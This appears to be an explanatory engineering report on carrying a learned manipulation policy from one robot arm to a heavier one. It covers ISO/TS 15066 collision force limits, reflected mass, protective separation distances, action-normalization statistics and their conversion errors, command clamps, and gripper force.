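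The effective mass of a body part can be larger than its actual mass. Zanella and colleagues note that a forearm has a mass of about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away. For a hand lying on the workbench, which cannot move away either, they let $m_H$ grow without limit. This makes $\mu$ equal to $m_R$, and the difference between the two robot arms reappears.

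| Contact | Force limit | $m_H$ | $k$ | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.73 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Forearm, free to move | 320 N | 2 kg | 40 N/mm | 1.28 m/s | 1.18 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.38 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand against the bench, brief contact | 280 N | no limit | 75 N/mm | 0.39 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Hand against the bench, lasting contact | 140 N | no limit | 75 N/mm | 0.19 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
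| Face, limit not doubled | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.14 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The company cannot correct the policy by multiplying all its speeds by one factor, because the right factor depends on which body part the arm hits and whether that part is free to move. To keep the force the same, arm B has to move at 62% of arm A's speed for the chest, 97% for a free hand, and 53% for a hand against the bench.

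By this formula, the company's measured speed of 0.4 m/s would be acceptable if the worker's hand were always free to move, because arm B would hit it with about 84 N. If the hand were trapped against the bench, the same speed would produce about 548 N, nearly twice the limit for even a brief contact. At arm A's old speed of 0.1 m/s, arm B would press the trapped hand with about 137 N, just under the strictest limit.

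The speed in all these calculations is the speed of the arm relative to the worker. If a worker leans toward arm B at 0.2 m/s, the arm can move toward the worker at no more than 0.25 m/s without exceeding the chest limit.

### How long the contact lasts

The choice between 280 N and 140 N for a trapped hand changes the permissible speed by a factor of two, and engineers have not always agreed on which limit applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) showed that ISO/TS 15066 defines its terms inconsistently. In one place "transient" contact means that the person can move away, and in another it also means that the contact is short. Many arms pull back when they detect a collision, so their contact with a trapped hand can be very short even though the person can't move away. One engineer might apply the formula with the 0.6 kg of a free hand, and another might insist on the limit for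 lasting contact.

For the four commercial arms that Kirschner and colleagues examined, the free-hand calculation allowed about 1.25 m/s or more. They didn't test those speeds for a trapped hand because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their measuring device could tolerate. ISO seems to have addressed the problem since. According to Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 considers separately whether the person can move away and how long the force lasts.

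Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter force limit wherever the robot could trap someone. For arm B, a sensible starting point is therefore 0.10 m/s near a hand that might rest on the bench. The company could justify 0.20 m/s only by showing that the arm reliably releases the hand within half a second. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) found in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* that one widely used industrial arm, the UR10e, never kept the measuring device clamped after an impact. That result depends on the controller and its safety settings, so it does not carry over to another arm.

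Pulling back quickly doesn't do much about the first peak. In the two-mass model, the force peaks after

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{k}}$$

This is about 39 milliseconds for arm B and a chest, and about 4 milliseconds for a free hand. A policy that issues a new plan every 0.3 seconds cannot respond in time. Thumm and colleagues report that even systems that detect contact from motor currents react too slowly to reduce the first peak much. Arm A's policy learned to back away from a push, which can shorten a contact, but only a lower approach speed limits the initial blow.

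Setting one fixed speed for every robot doesn't solve the problem either. Thumm and colleagues describe a reduced-speed mode in the 2024 draft, in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe, but they object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed. At 0.25 m/s, arm A presses a trapped hand with about 181 N and arm B with about 342 N.

### How heavy an arm is in a collision

Counting half the moving mass is a crude estimate, because the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. A single hinged bar shows why. Take a uniform bar of mass $M$ and length $L$ that swings around one end. Its moment of inertia is $I = ML^2/3$. If someone pushes sideways at a distance $r$ from the hinge with force $F$, that point accelerates at $Fr^2/I$. The bar therefore behaves like a mass of

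$$m = \frac{I}{r^2} = \frac{M L^2}{3 r^2}$$

A 12 kg bar hinged at one end has an effective mass of 4 kg at the tip and 16 kg halfway along when pushed sideways. The half-mass rule gives 6 kg in both places, which is too high at the tip and much too low in the middle. If the push is along the bar's length, the bar cannot turn on its hinge and the effective mass is infinite. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 tells engineers to avoid contact in poses close to this one.

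For a real arm, engineers call the same quantity the reflected mass. They compute it as

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^T J(q)\, D(q)^{-1} J(q)^T u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, $u$ is a unit vector in the direction of the blow, and $D(q)$ is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard it is to accelerate the joints. The Jacobian $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. For the hinged bar, $J$ is $r$ and $D$ is $I$, so the formula reduces to $I/r^2$.

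An error in the estimated effective mass matters most when a hand is trapped, which is also the most dangerous contact. If arm B's true effective mass were 50 kg instead of 25 kg, its chest limit would fall from 0.45 to 0.38 m/s. If it were 12.5 kg, the limit would rise to 0.57 m/s. The limit for a free hand would barely change, but doubling the mass cuts the limit for a trapped hand by 29%.

An engineer may also struggle to find the data. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer figures for individual link masses for only one of their four arms, the UR10e. They used the half-mass rule to calculate its effective mass as 10.9 kg. Svarny and colleagues applied the same rule to the same model and got about 15 kg. Their arm had a 1.8 kg protective cover, but this explains only a small part of the difference. For brief contact with a trapped hand, the formula gives a speed limit of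 0.31 m/s with the lower mass and 0.26 m/s with the higher mass.

The low-level controller can also change the effective mass. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi simulated a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raised the permissible speed. If arm A relied on such a controller and arm B doesn't have one, a speed that was safe on arm A could be too fast on arm B, even if their links are identical.

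### What the impact measurements found

Svarny and colleagues tested the formula by driving two real arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, into a force gauge that imitated the back of a hand on a table. They ran more than 400 impacts with each arm, moving straight down at speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. It was generally highest low down and close to the robot's base.

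At 0.20 m/s, an equation fitted to the UR10e measurements gives a force of about 400 N at the lowest measured position closest to the base and about 140 N at the highest, farthest one. The ISO formula, with an estimated mass of 15 kg, gives 212 N at every position. An engineer who relied on the formula would run the arm too fast near the base and needlessly slowly farther out.

Replacing the half-mass estimate with the reflected mass can allow a more dangerous speed, even though Thumm and colleagues argue for the change and Zanella and colleagues expect the reflected mass to be closer to the mass that a person feels. Kirschner and colleagues measured the forces on a trapped hand with a Franka arm. The half-mass rule gave 5.5 kg and a speed of 0.40 m/s, and the forces at two positions were 289 N and 228 N, fairly close to the 280 N limit. The reflected mass was only 2.9 kg, which allowed 0.55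 m/s, and the forces rose to 413 N and 347 N.

This result comes from one arm in two positions, so it doesn't show that the reflected mass is wrong. More likely, the two-mass model leaves something out, and the half-mass rule happened to compensate by overestimating the mass. The model doesn't include a motor that keeps pushing after contact. Kirschner and colleagues say that a realistic model would need the arm's contact sensitivity, force thresholds and braking distance, which depend on its sensors and controller.

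Other arms did worse with the half-mass rule itself. At a speed that should have kept the force within 280 N, a Techman TM5 hit the simulated hand with 427 N at one position. This is surprising because Kirschner and colleagues had used the mass of the whole arm, including parts that don't move, which should have made the predicted force too high. For a person's back, the predictions were mostly too high, by more than 100 N. The researchers conclude that engineers should not use the formula to estimate the force of a brief impact on a trapped hand.

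The company can still use the formula to compare the two arms and choose a speed for the first impact test. Arm B's limit of 0.20 m/s for a brief contact with a trapped hand should not go into the controller without measurements, particularly at low positions near the base. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a suitable speed by measurement for one position and one body part, or about 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts. Svarny and colleagues trained their equation on 27 combinations of position and speed per arm. It never underestimated the force by more than 9.3%, so they suggest adding 10% to its predictions.

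### Hard fingers and sharp tools

A force that is harmless across a broad surface can cut skin at an edge. ISO/TS 15066 therefore limits pressure as well as force. If $p$ is the permitted pressure and $A$ is the contact area, the force may not exceed $pA$. Permissible speed is proportional to permissible force, so when pressure is the tighter limit, halving the contact area halves the permissible speed.

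Zanella and colleagues take the tabulated forces to apply to a contact area of at most 1 cm². On that reading, if the edge of one of arm B's hard fingers makes contact over only 0.25 cm², the chest limit drops from 0.45 to 0.11 m/s. They also scale the speed up for larger areas, but the separate limit on force still applies, so arm A's soft fingers may not be allowed to move faster than the table above indicates.

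The pressure limits may be too high for sharp edges. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests on tissue in which sharp or edged objects damaged trapped skin at loads within the ISO limits. When the body part could move away, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. If arm B holds a screwdriver or a part with a burr, the company should cover the edge or keep it away from people, because a speed calculated for a blunt gripper wouldn't protect the worker.

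### Stopping before contact

While arm B fetches the next part, the company can avoid the contact problem by making the arm stop before the worker reaches it. The protective separation distance is the gap that must remain when a sensor detects the person. It has to cover how far both of them travel before the arm is still. With constant braking, the distance is

$$S = v_H\,(t_r + t_s) + v_R\, t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_R\, t_s + C + Z$$

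Here $v_H$ is the person's speed and $v_R$ is the robot's speed toward the person. The reaction time $t_r$ runs from when the person becomes detectable until braking starts, and the stopping time $t_s$ runs from then until the robot stops. $C$ allows for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Thumm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s as the highest speed of a person's body parts, which is a brisk walking pace. Suppose both arms move at 0.6 m/s and start braking after 0.1 s. Arm A then needs 0.15 s to stop and the heavier arm B needs 0.4 s. Before the allowances $C$ and $Z$, the distances are

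$$S_A = 1.6 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times 0.15 \approx 0.51 \text{ m}$$

$$S_B = 1.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.98 \text{ m}$$

A policy that learned on arm A to stop when a person came within 0.6 m would therefore stop too late on arm B, even if it recognized the person perfectly.

Most of the extra distance comes from the worker's movement. Arm B brakes for a quarter of a second longer, and in that time the worker walks another 40 cm. The arm travels only 7.5 cm farther. Slowing arm B still helps a great deal because a slower arm stops sooner. If its braking deceleration stays the same, arm B can use arm A's distance at about 0.27 m/s, less than half the original speed.

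Reaction time is just as important. At these speeds, every additional tenth of a second adds 22 cm to the required distance. If the company relied on the policy to notice the worker and the reaction took 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, arm B would need 1.86 m. A separate sensor that directly triggers the brakes avoids that delay.

The stopping times here are invented but plausible. Svarny and colleagues ran their UR10e with a safety setting that allowed up to 0.3 s for a stop, which would require a distance of 0.79 m under the same assumptions. The company should measure arm B's stopping time with its real payload, at full reach and at the highest speed the controller permits. A hand can also move faster than a person walks, and at 2 m/s the distances for arms A and B grow to about 0.6 m and 1.2 m.

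A fixed distance is cautious because it is calculated as if the robot were always heading toward the person. Thumm and colleagues describe systems that continuously track the person and calculate where both could be before the robot stops. Such a robot can keep working with someone only about 0.2 m away if the tracking is reliable and its errors have known bounds.

Arm B and the worker have to come together at the handover, so the arm must slow to a contact speed before the worker is within reach. Its stopping distance determines where it begins to slow. The contact speed depends partly on the layout of the bench. If the worker takes the part just above the bench, the arm could trap a hand, so the contact speed should start at 0.10 m/s. If the company moves the handover into open space, where neither the hand nor the chest has anything behind it, the chest limit of 0.45 m/s applies for blunt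 contact, minus any margin based on the impact tests. The policy's approach speed of 0.4 m/s would be 0.05 m/s below that limit before any margin is subtracted. At the bench, arm B's controller would have to hold the arm to a quarter of the policy's speed.

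## Checking what the policy's movement commands mean on the new robot

Near the bench, arm B should start at about 0.10 m/s, but the company measured it approaching the dummy hand at 0.4 m/s. Like most such networks, the policy's network outputs numbers on an abstract scale rather than speeds in meters per second, and the robot's software and controller convert them into motion. If one of these conversions is wrong for arm B, the arm moves at the wrong speed regardless of what the policy has learned.

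### From a network output to a speed

A joint angle in radians and a hand movement in millimeters differ greatly in size, so developers rescale every command to a standard range before training. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give a common formula for this action normalization:

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a - q_{01}}{q_{99} - q_{01}} - 1$$

Here $a$ is the physical command in one dimension, such as a movement along one axis. Of the recorded commands, 1% lie below $q_{01}$ and 99% lie below $q_{99}$, so nearly all of them end up between −1 and 1. When the robot runs, its software reverses the calculation. If each command is a displacement, multiplying by the control rate $f$ gives the speed:

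$$v = f\left[q_{01} + \frac{\tilde a + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01})\right]$$

On a robot whose recorded steps range from −20 to +20 mm, an output of 0.2 means a step of 4 mm. At 5 Hz (five commands per second), the arm moves at 20 mm/s. On a robot that runs at 15 Hz with the same range, the same output gives 60 mm/s. If the team also computes a new range of ±30 mm, the step grows to 6 mm and the speed to 90 mm/s.

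The arm now moves 4.5 times as fast for the same output. If arm A and arm B differed by that factor, an approach at 0.1 m/s on arm A would run at 0.45 m/s on arm B, which is arm B's chest limit. Control rates often differ by more than this. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the open model OpenVLA at 5 commands per second and π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, at 50.

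Fine-tuning on recordings made at 15 Hz teaches the policy to take smaller steps, but only in situations like those in the recordings. If none of the recordings show a hand, the policy may still respond to one with its old output, applied at the new scale.

A stop command can also go wrong, because an output of zero means the middle of the range, which may not be zero movement. Suppose arm B's operators moved it toward the worker in steps of up to 30 mm and back in steps of up to 20 mm. The range is then −20 to +30 mm, so an output of zero moves the arm 5 mm toward the worker. At 15 Hz, the arm drifts at 75 mm/s. Models that normalize with the mean and standard deviation have the same problem, because zero then means the average recorded movement.

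The conversion formula also differs between programs. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) gives it as $a = q_{01} + z\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$, with outputs from 0 to 1. With a range of ±20 mm, an output of 0.2 means −12 mm under this formula, but +4 mm if outputs run from −1 to 1. In this example, software that applies the 0-to-1 formula to a policy with outputs from −1 to 1 moves the arm three times as fast in the opposite direction.

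Rare movements can be lost at this stage. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of percentile normalization that reduces commands outside the percentile range to the nearest limit. A quick withdrawal from a worker's hand may take up far less than 1% of the recorded steps, so it hardly affects the percentiles, and the limit slows it to the speed of ordinary work before training begins.

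### Where a command starts and which way it points

A 4 mm step has to be measured from some starting point. *VLA Foundry* (Mercat, Keh and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that can express every movement in a chunk relative to one anchor, a pose of the hand. Twenty steps of 4 mm then appear as 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 80 mm. If arm B's software instead measures each number from the previous position, the movements total 840 mm. At 15 Hz, the arm would have to average 630 mm/s instead of 60 mm/s.

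Software that adds up movement steps can start each step from the arm's measured position or from its last target. If it uses the measured position, a heavy part can make the arm sink slowly when the policy commands no movement. The arm sags slightly below its target, the next command makes the sagged position the new target, and the arm sags again. Starting from the last target prevents this, but if a person blocks the arm, the target keeps moving ahead and the controller pushes harder. At a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, a target 40 mm beyond the robot's blocked hand produces a push of 200 N.

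Absolute commands give a position instead of a step. Repeating one holds the arm still, and small errors don't accumulate. But both robots must measure position from the same origin and along the same axes. If arm B's origin is 10 cm from the one in the policy's training data, the first command sends the arm 10 cm off course as fast as the controller allows. Relative commands still work when the origin is shifted, but not when the axes are rotated. If the arm is mounted facing the other way, a command to move away from the worker will move it toward the worker.

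Commands can also refer to the joints instead of the hand. If a joint turns at 0.2 rad/s, a hand 0.5 m from it moves at 0.1 m/s and a hand 1 m from it moves at 0.2 m/s, so the same command moves the hand faster on a longer arm. Commands for the hand avoid this, although the elbow may still swing quickly while the hand moves slowly.

The same research arm can be used with two kinds of joint command. *Normalization statistics*, Hugging Face's copy of the documentation for openpi (Physical Intelligence's open release of its π0 models), states that the base models output joint angles, at 20 Hz for the Franka arm. In DROID, a widely used research setup with the same arm, the commands are joint velocities at 15 Hz. If a program commands a joint to hold still at 0.5 rad but the controller reads that number as a velocity, the joint turns at 0.5 rad/s, and a hand 0.8 m from the joint moves at 0.4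 m/s.

### Stiffness and delay

Even a correct command doesn't move the arm instantly. A simple position controller drives the arm at a speed proportional to its distance from the target, $v = K(x_{\text{target}} - x)$, so an arm moving steadily trails its target by $v/K$. Suppose the policy sees the arm reach a certain point and stops issuing new steps. With a delay of $t_d$ between the image and the controller's response, the arm travels on for

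$$d = v\left(t_d + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

At 0.4 m/s, with a delay of 0.05 s and $K = 10$ per second, the arm travels 6 cm after the policy stops issuing steps. If $1/K$ is 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s, it travels 14 cm. Suppose arm A is the one that travels 6 cm, and the policy learned on it to stop issuing steps when the gripper is 10 cm from a hand. Arm A then stops 4 cm short of the hand, but the softer arm hits the hand. Raising the stiffness shortens the distance, but a stiffer controller pushes harder when something blocks the arm and can overshoot its targets, as the simulated arm with doubled gain did in the first section.

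The effect of a late command depends on its type. If the policy's computer stalls for 0.3 s, an arm under position control reaches its last target and stops. An arm under velocity control may keep moving at its last speed, which at 0.4 m/s takes it another 12 cm. The company should find out how arm B's controller handles a missing command. Many controllers can stop the arm after a timeout, but someone has to set the length of the timeout.

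### Decoding the right outputs with the wrong statistics

Developers usually store the statistics in a small file beside the weights, and a setting selects which file the robot's software loads. Tai tested what happens when the setting selects the file for a related dataset. He normalized the commands in recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, using the correct statistics. He then converted them back with either the correct or the wrong statistics and replayed them from the same starting positions. He did not run a policy, so the model's skill could not affect the result.

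With the wrong statistics, success fell from 28 of 28 replays to 2 of 28 in one group of tasks, and from 26 of 26 to none in another. When Tai moved the statistics only a quarter of the way toward the wrong values, success still fell to 17 of 28 in the first group and 9 of 26 in the second.

These replays exaggerate the loss in one respect, because they cannot react when the arm misses its target, whereas a policy with cameras might correct some of the error. But the mistake was milder than the one the company could make, because the wrong statistics came from neighboring task collections in the same benchmark and the gripper command did not change.

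Tai proposes converting a set of normalized commands with both sets of statistics and averaging the distance between the results. This check takes minutes, requires neither the model nor the robot, and would catch the wrong statistics file. However, the average doesn't reliably predict how much task success will fall. In the first group of tasks, the statistics with the smallest average shift resulted in 5 successes, while statistics with a larger shift resulted in 8. To judge how cautiously the robot will move, the company should convert the differences to millimeters per second and look separately at movement toward the worker.

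### Reusing the old statistics or computing new ones

The openpi documentation suggests reusing the original statistics if a developer's robot matches one of nine listed setups, because the commands will then be more like those the model was trained on. It also recommends always trying both the original statistics and new ones, and keeping whichever works better for the task. BEHAVIOR, a Stanford robotics challenge, has developers compute new statistics before they fine-tune π0.5. In Hugging Face's *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a developer reports finding no statistics to reuse in a released version of π0.5.

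The advice to try both options is sensible for task success, but the option that succeeds more often may not leave the safer approach speed. The simplified policy from the section on fine-tuning shows how the options differ. On arm A, it moved at 0.5 m/s in an empty scene and 0.1 m/s near a hand. Suppose arm A's range, converted to speed, was ±1 m/s, so the policy's outputs for those speeds were 0.5 and 0.1. Arm B's operators drive it at 0.8 m/s and never record a scene with a hand in it.

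If the company reuses the old range, training raises the output for an empty scene to 0.8. The learned slowdown stays at 0.4 m/s, so arm B approaches a hand at 0.4 m/s. If the company computes a new range and gets ±1.6 m/s, the recorded speed of 0.8 m/s corresponds to an output of 0.5, which the policy already produces. Near a hand it still outputs 0.1, which now means 0.16 m/s, so arm B slows by the same proportion as the old arm rather than by the same number of meters per second.

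The apparent advantage of new statistics is unreliable because the range depends on the fastest recorded steps, not the typical ones. If arm B's operators sometimes move the empty gripper quickly back to the parts tray, the new range might be ±2.4 m/s. The recorded 0.8 m/s then corresponds to an output of 0.33. Near a hand, the reduction of 0.4 brings the output to −0.07, and the arm backs away at 0.16 m/s. Neither choice of statistics produces the 0.10 m/s that the bench requires, except by luck.

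There is little evidence from real fine-tuning. In *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, oku006 compared the two options using 33 training episodes on a Franka arm. The operator moved about five times more slowly than the average in DROID, so the old range squeezed the new commands into a narrow band. The errors on five held-out episodes were almost identical, at 0.0187 rad/s with the old statistics and 0.0190 rad/s with the new ones.

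This result from one user's small test is useful and agrees with the simplified policy, in which both options also learned the recorded speed. The test used five episodes from the same task as the training data and ran without a robot, so it cannot show how either version would move near an unexpected hand.

If the company mixes recordings from both arms, it also has to decide whether they share one range. *DUO Policy* (2026) describes this problem for policies that learn from both human hands and robots. Hands make much larger movements, so shared statistics compress the robot's fine corrections into a narrow band near zero. The developers therefore gave each body its own statistics. Arm A's slow approach could be compressed in the same way if arm B's recordings are much faster. With separate statistics, though, the same output means different speeds on the two arms, so examples of caution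 on arm A carry over to arm B only relative to arm B's own range of speeds.

### Setting the range before collecting demonstrations

Hong and colleagues tested five ways of handling statistics on a real robot with two six-jointed arms. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five tasks one after another, in four different orders, and scored ten runs per task from 0 to 100. In each stage, about a fifth of the training batches came from earlier tasks.

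Their own method, Foresight Action Normalization (FAN), sets the range before the first task. Operators record eight trajectories that cover the movements they expect the robot to need, such as reaching, pushing and turning the wrist at different heights. The team computes the percentiles once and never changes them.

| How the team set the statistics | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks |
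|---|---|---|
| Separately for each task | 62.0 | −6.3 |
| From the first task, then fixed | 77.0 | +0.4 |
| Separately in training, but from the first task when running | 25.9 | −1.4 |
| Recomputed at every stage | 59.0 | −22.7 |
| FAN: from eight general recordings, then fixed | 95.3 | +0.1 |

The lowest score came from training with one set of statistics and running with another, the same mistake Tai made deliberately in simulation. This test ran a real policy with cameras, so visual feedback does not make up for wrong statistics.

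The loss of 22.7 points with recomputed statistics may be more relevant to learned caution. The policy practiced its earlier tasks throughout and still got worse at them, while the two methods with a fixed range lost almost nothing. A changing scale can evidently damage behavior the policy has already learned. But the robot stayed the same in these tests, so the earlier tasks always needed the same physical movements. Arm B needs different ones, so preserving arm A's movements exactly would not be enough.

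A fixed range also has to be the right width. Using the first task's range, the policy scored 97.2 in two sequences but only 45.7 and 68.0 in the others, which began with pressing a button and placing a cola can. Later tasks in those sequences needed larger movements than the first, so their normalized values became very large. When Hong and colleagues made FAN's range 2.5 times wider, the score fell by about 24 points in both sequences they tested.

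Too wide a range also makes slow movement less accurate. An output error of 0.02 shifts each step by 0.4 mm with a range of ±20 mm and by 1 mm with ±50 mm. At 15 Hz, that is 6 or 15 mm/s of unintended motion. The company could use the method for arm B by recording a few general trajectories, including slow approaches to the dummy hand at the calculated speed, and fixing the range before it collects demonstrations. Hong and colleagues measured task progress, not speed or contact, so it is unknown whether FAN would keep arm B's movements careful.

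### Separating direction from distance

Different ranges on different axes can also change a movement's direction. Suppose a policy outputs 0.2 for both "forward" and "up". With ranges of ±20 mm on both axes, the robot's hand rises at 45 degrees. If the new robot's ranges are ±30 mm forward and ±10 mm up, the steps become 6 mm and 2 mm, and its hand rises at 18 degrees. A path that cleared the worker's hand on the old robot may now hit it. Off-center ranges can reverse a movement. Duan and colleagues give a real example in which a small upward step, normalized with one dataset's statistics, becomes a downward step with another's.

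Direction-Scale Decomposition (DSD) splits each translation into a length and a direction, and each rotation into an angle and an axis. The directions don't depend on dataset statistics, so a wrong range can no longer bend the path.

The simulation experiments used policies trained on one robot dataset or on a mixture of five, which covered three types of arm, with 300 trials per policy. Adding the four extra datasets lowered the ordinary policy's success rate from 40.0% to 33.0% but raised the DSD policy's from 40.7% to 43.3%. On a real Franka arm, with 30 trials on each of four tasks, DSD raised average success from 60.0% to 73.3% without robot pretraining and from 65.0% to 76.7% with it. The simulated gains were uneven across tasks. The experiments also don't show transfer to an unseen robot, because the mixture contained data from every type of arm tested.

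Duan and colleagues also trained policies to trace a triangle from demonstrations at five speeds. DSD reduced the average path error by 20.5% with ordinary binning and by 10.1% with a method that fits smooth curves to the commands. But with the curve method, a rotation limit stopped two of ten runs both with and without DSD. The path error does not measure speed. DSD still has to convert its length output back to millimeters, so a wrong range or control rate makes the arm move in the right direction but too fast.

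### Four checks on the robot

The company does these checks with nobody within reach of the arm and a low speed limit already active in arm B's controller. It starts with the parts of the system that don't involve the network, because a fault there would make every later measurement harder to interpret.

An engineer can check the commands by replaying recorded actions. They take a demonstration from arm B, normalize it with the statistics saved at training, convert it back with the program that will run the robot, and send the result to the arm. The two conversions need to read their statistics from separate files, because errors in the statistics cancel out when both use the same file. If everything is right, the arm retraces the recording at the original speed, except for any peaks that the cutoff has flattened. A wrong frame mirrors or rotates the path, and a wrong origin makes the arm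 jump at the start. Positions and speeds are better evidence than task success, because between 2 and 7 of every 30 replays failed in Tai's simulations even with the correct statistics.

To log commanded and measured speed, the engineer now runs the policy on the arm and records the raw output, the command in physical units, the time of each command and the arm's measured position. The timestamps matter because a program set to 15 Hz may run at a different rate. The engineer also checks the normalized values, because a value far outside the usual scale almost always indicates bad statistics or corrupt data, according to the documentation for OpenTau, a library for training robot policies.

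| What the log shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Every speed is wrong by the same factor | Control rate or width of the range |
| The arm creeps while the policy should be holding still | Off-center range, or sagging under load |
| The arm keeps turning at a steady speed | Angles sent to a velocity controller |
| The path bends, but only in diagonal movements | Different errors in the ranges of the axes |
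| Commands are right, but the arm lags and runs on after a stop | Soft controller or delay |

The engineer runs the whole task at perhaps a quarter of normal speed, then raises the speed in steps and measures the approach and the stop each time. One fault can appear only at reduced speed. If the controller slows the arm but the policy keeps issuing full-size steps, the target position gets far ahead of the arm, and the arm keeps moving for seconds after the policy has stopped. The engineer can avoid this by shrinking the policy's steps. A run without faults at a quarter of normal speed doesn't show that the arm is safe at full speed, because its stopping distance grows with speed.

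**Set clamps for this robot.** A clamp limits each step after the conversion to physical units. For a maximum speed $v_{\max}$, the longest permitted step is

$$\Delta_{\max} = \frac{v_{\max}}{f}$$

At 15 Hz, a speed limit of 0.10 m/s allows 6.7 mm of movement per command. At 5 Hz, the same limit allows 20 mm, so an engineer who copied a 20 mm clamp from a 5 Hz robot to arm B, which runs at 15 Hz, would permit 0.30 m/s. The clamp should scale every axis by the same factor, because cutting each axis separately changes the direction of the movement. Arm B's own controller also needs a limit on the arm's actual movement, since a clamp on commands cannot stop an arm that overshoots or sags.

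A clamp can hide a policy's failure to slow down. If the policy commands 0.4 m/s throughout the approach, the logged speed stays at 0.10 m/s, which looks like careful movement. The engineer should record how often the clamp acts. In oku006's test, the controller would have cut off 1.8% of commands with the old statistics and 2.8% with the new ones. If arm B's clamp acts on most commands near the hand, the policy is not slowing down enough on its own, and the company has to treat the clamp as the only thing keeping the approach slow.

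## Resetting grip force and contact detection

The checks so far cover how arm B moves, but its gripper needs separate checks. Arm A's policy usually closes the fingers on a part by commanding an opening width, such as 38 mm, without specifying a force. The same width can hold a part gently on one robot and crush it on another, even if the software converts the number correctly.

### From an opening width to a force

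Suppose a rigid part is 40 mm wide and the policy commands 38 mm. The fingers touch the part at 40 mm, and the motor tries to close them by another 2 mm. Fingers and pads give way like springs, so the grip force is roughly

$$F = k\,(w_{\text{part}} - w_{\text{command}})$$

where $k$ is the combined stiffness. If arm A's soft fingers have a stiffness of 2.5 N/mm, they press with 5 N. Arm B's hard fingers, at 20 N/mm, press with 40 N.

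The springs act one behind the other, so the softest one dominates:

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k_{\text{fingers}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{pads}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{part}}}$$

If the company glues pads with a stiffness of about 2.9 N/mm onto arm B's fingers, the combined stiffness drops from 20 to 2.5 N/mm and the grip force returns to 5 N. A soft object also lowers the combined stiffness. With a sponge of 1 N/mm between the fingers, the same 2 mm gives 1.4 N on arm A and 1.9 N on arm B, so a trial with a sponge would not reveal the problem.

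Many policies express the width as a fraction of the full opening, so the same command produces different widths on different grippers. "Half closed" means 42.5 mm on a gripper that opens to 85 mm and 70 mm on one that opens to 140 mm. With a 60 mm cup, the first gripper's target is 17.5 mm past contact, while the second gripper stops before touching the cup. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared two grippers, the Robotiq 2F-85 and 2F-140, in setups that differed only in maximum opening. The researchers trained one model per gripper to predict where the fingers could wrap around an object, then tested each model against results from the other gripper. Predictions from the model trained on the wider gripper overlapped with the correct regions by 63%, compared with only 27% for the model trained on the narrower one, because the narrower gripper cannot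 wrap around most objects and so supplied few successful examples.

The force rises with the commanded width only until the motor reaches its limit. For hard objects such as steel, Robotiq lists measured forces of 25 to 220 N for the 2F-85 and 15 to 120 N for the 2F-140. On soft rubber, the maximums drop to 115 and 75 N. A "close fully" command that was harmless with arm A's weak motor could make a 2F-85 at full force press more than ten times as hard.

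The lower end of a gripper's force range can also rule out a gentle grip. A data sheet from Robotiq (2020) gives 20 to 185 N for another gripper, the Hand-E, so its lowest force setting is four times arm A's 5 N. The Hand-E closes at 20 to 150 mm/s, and speed affects the force too. If the gripper takes 20 ms to stop after contact, its fingers travel another 0.4 mm at the lowest speed and 3 mm at the highest. At a stiffness of 20 N/mm, that adds 8 N and 60 N respectively.

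### How hard the fingers have to hold

Two fingers hold a part by friction. If each presses with a force $F$, the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, and the arm accelerates a part of mass $m$ upward at $a$, the part stays in place when

$$2\mu F \ge m\,(g + a)$$

To accelerate a 0.3 kg part upward at 5 m/s², each finger has to press with at least 4.4 N if the part is dry ($\mu = 0.5$) and 11.1 N if it is oily ($\mu = 0.2$). Arm A's 5 N grip therefore holds the dry part but drops the oily one. The same command on arm B produces 40 N, which holds both but breaks a part that cracks at 30 N.

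Turning the condition around gives the highest acceleration that a grip can survive:

$$a_{\max} = \frac{2\mu F}{m} - g$$

With 5 N and $\mu = 0.5$, this limit is 6.9 m/s². Braking a downward movement counts as upward acceleration, so an arm that moves down at 0.6 m/s and stops in 0.05 s accelerates at 12 m/s² and drops the part. The company should test the gentle grip together with the arm's emergency stop, because a part that falls during the stop may land on the worker.

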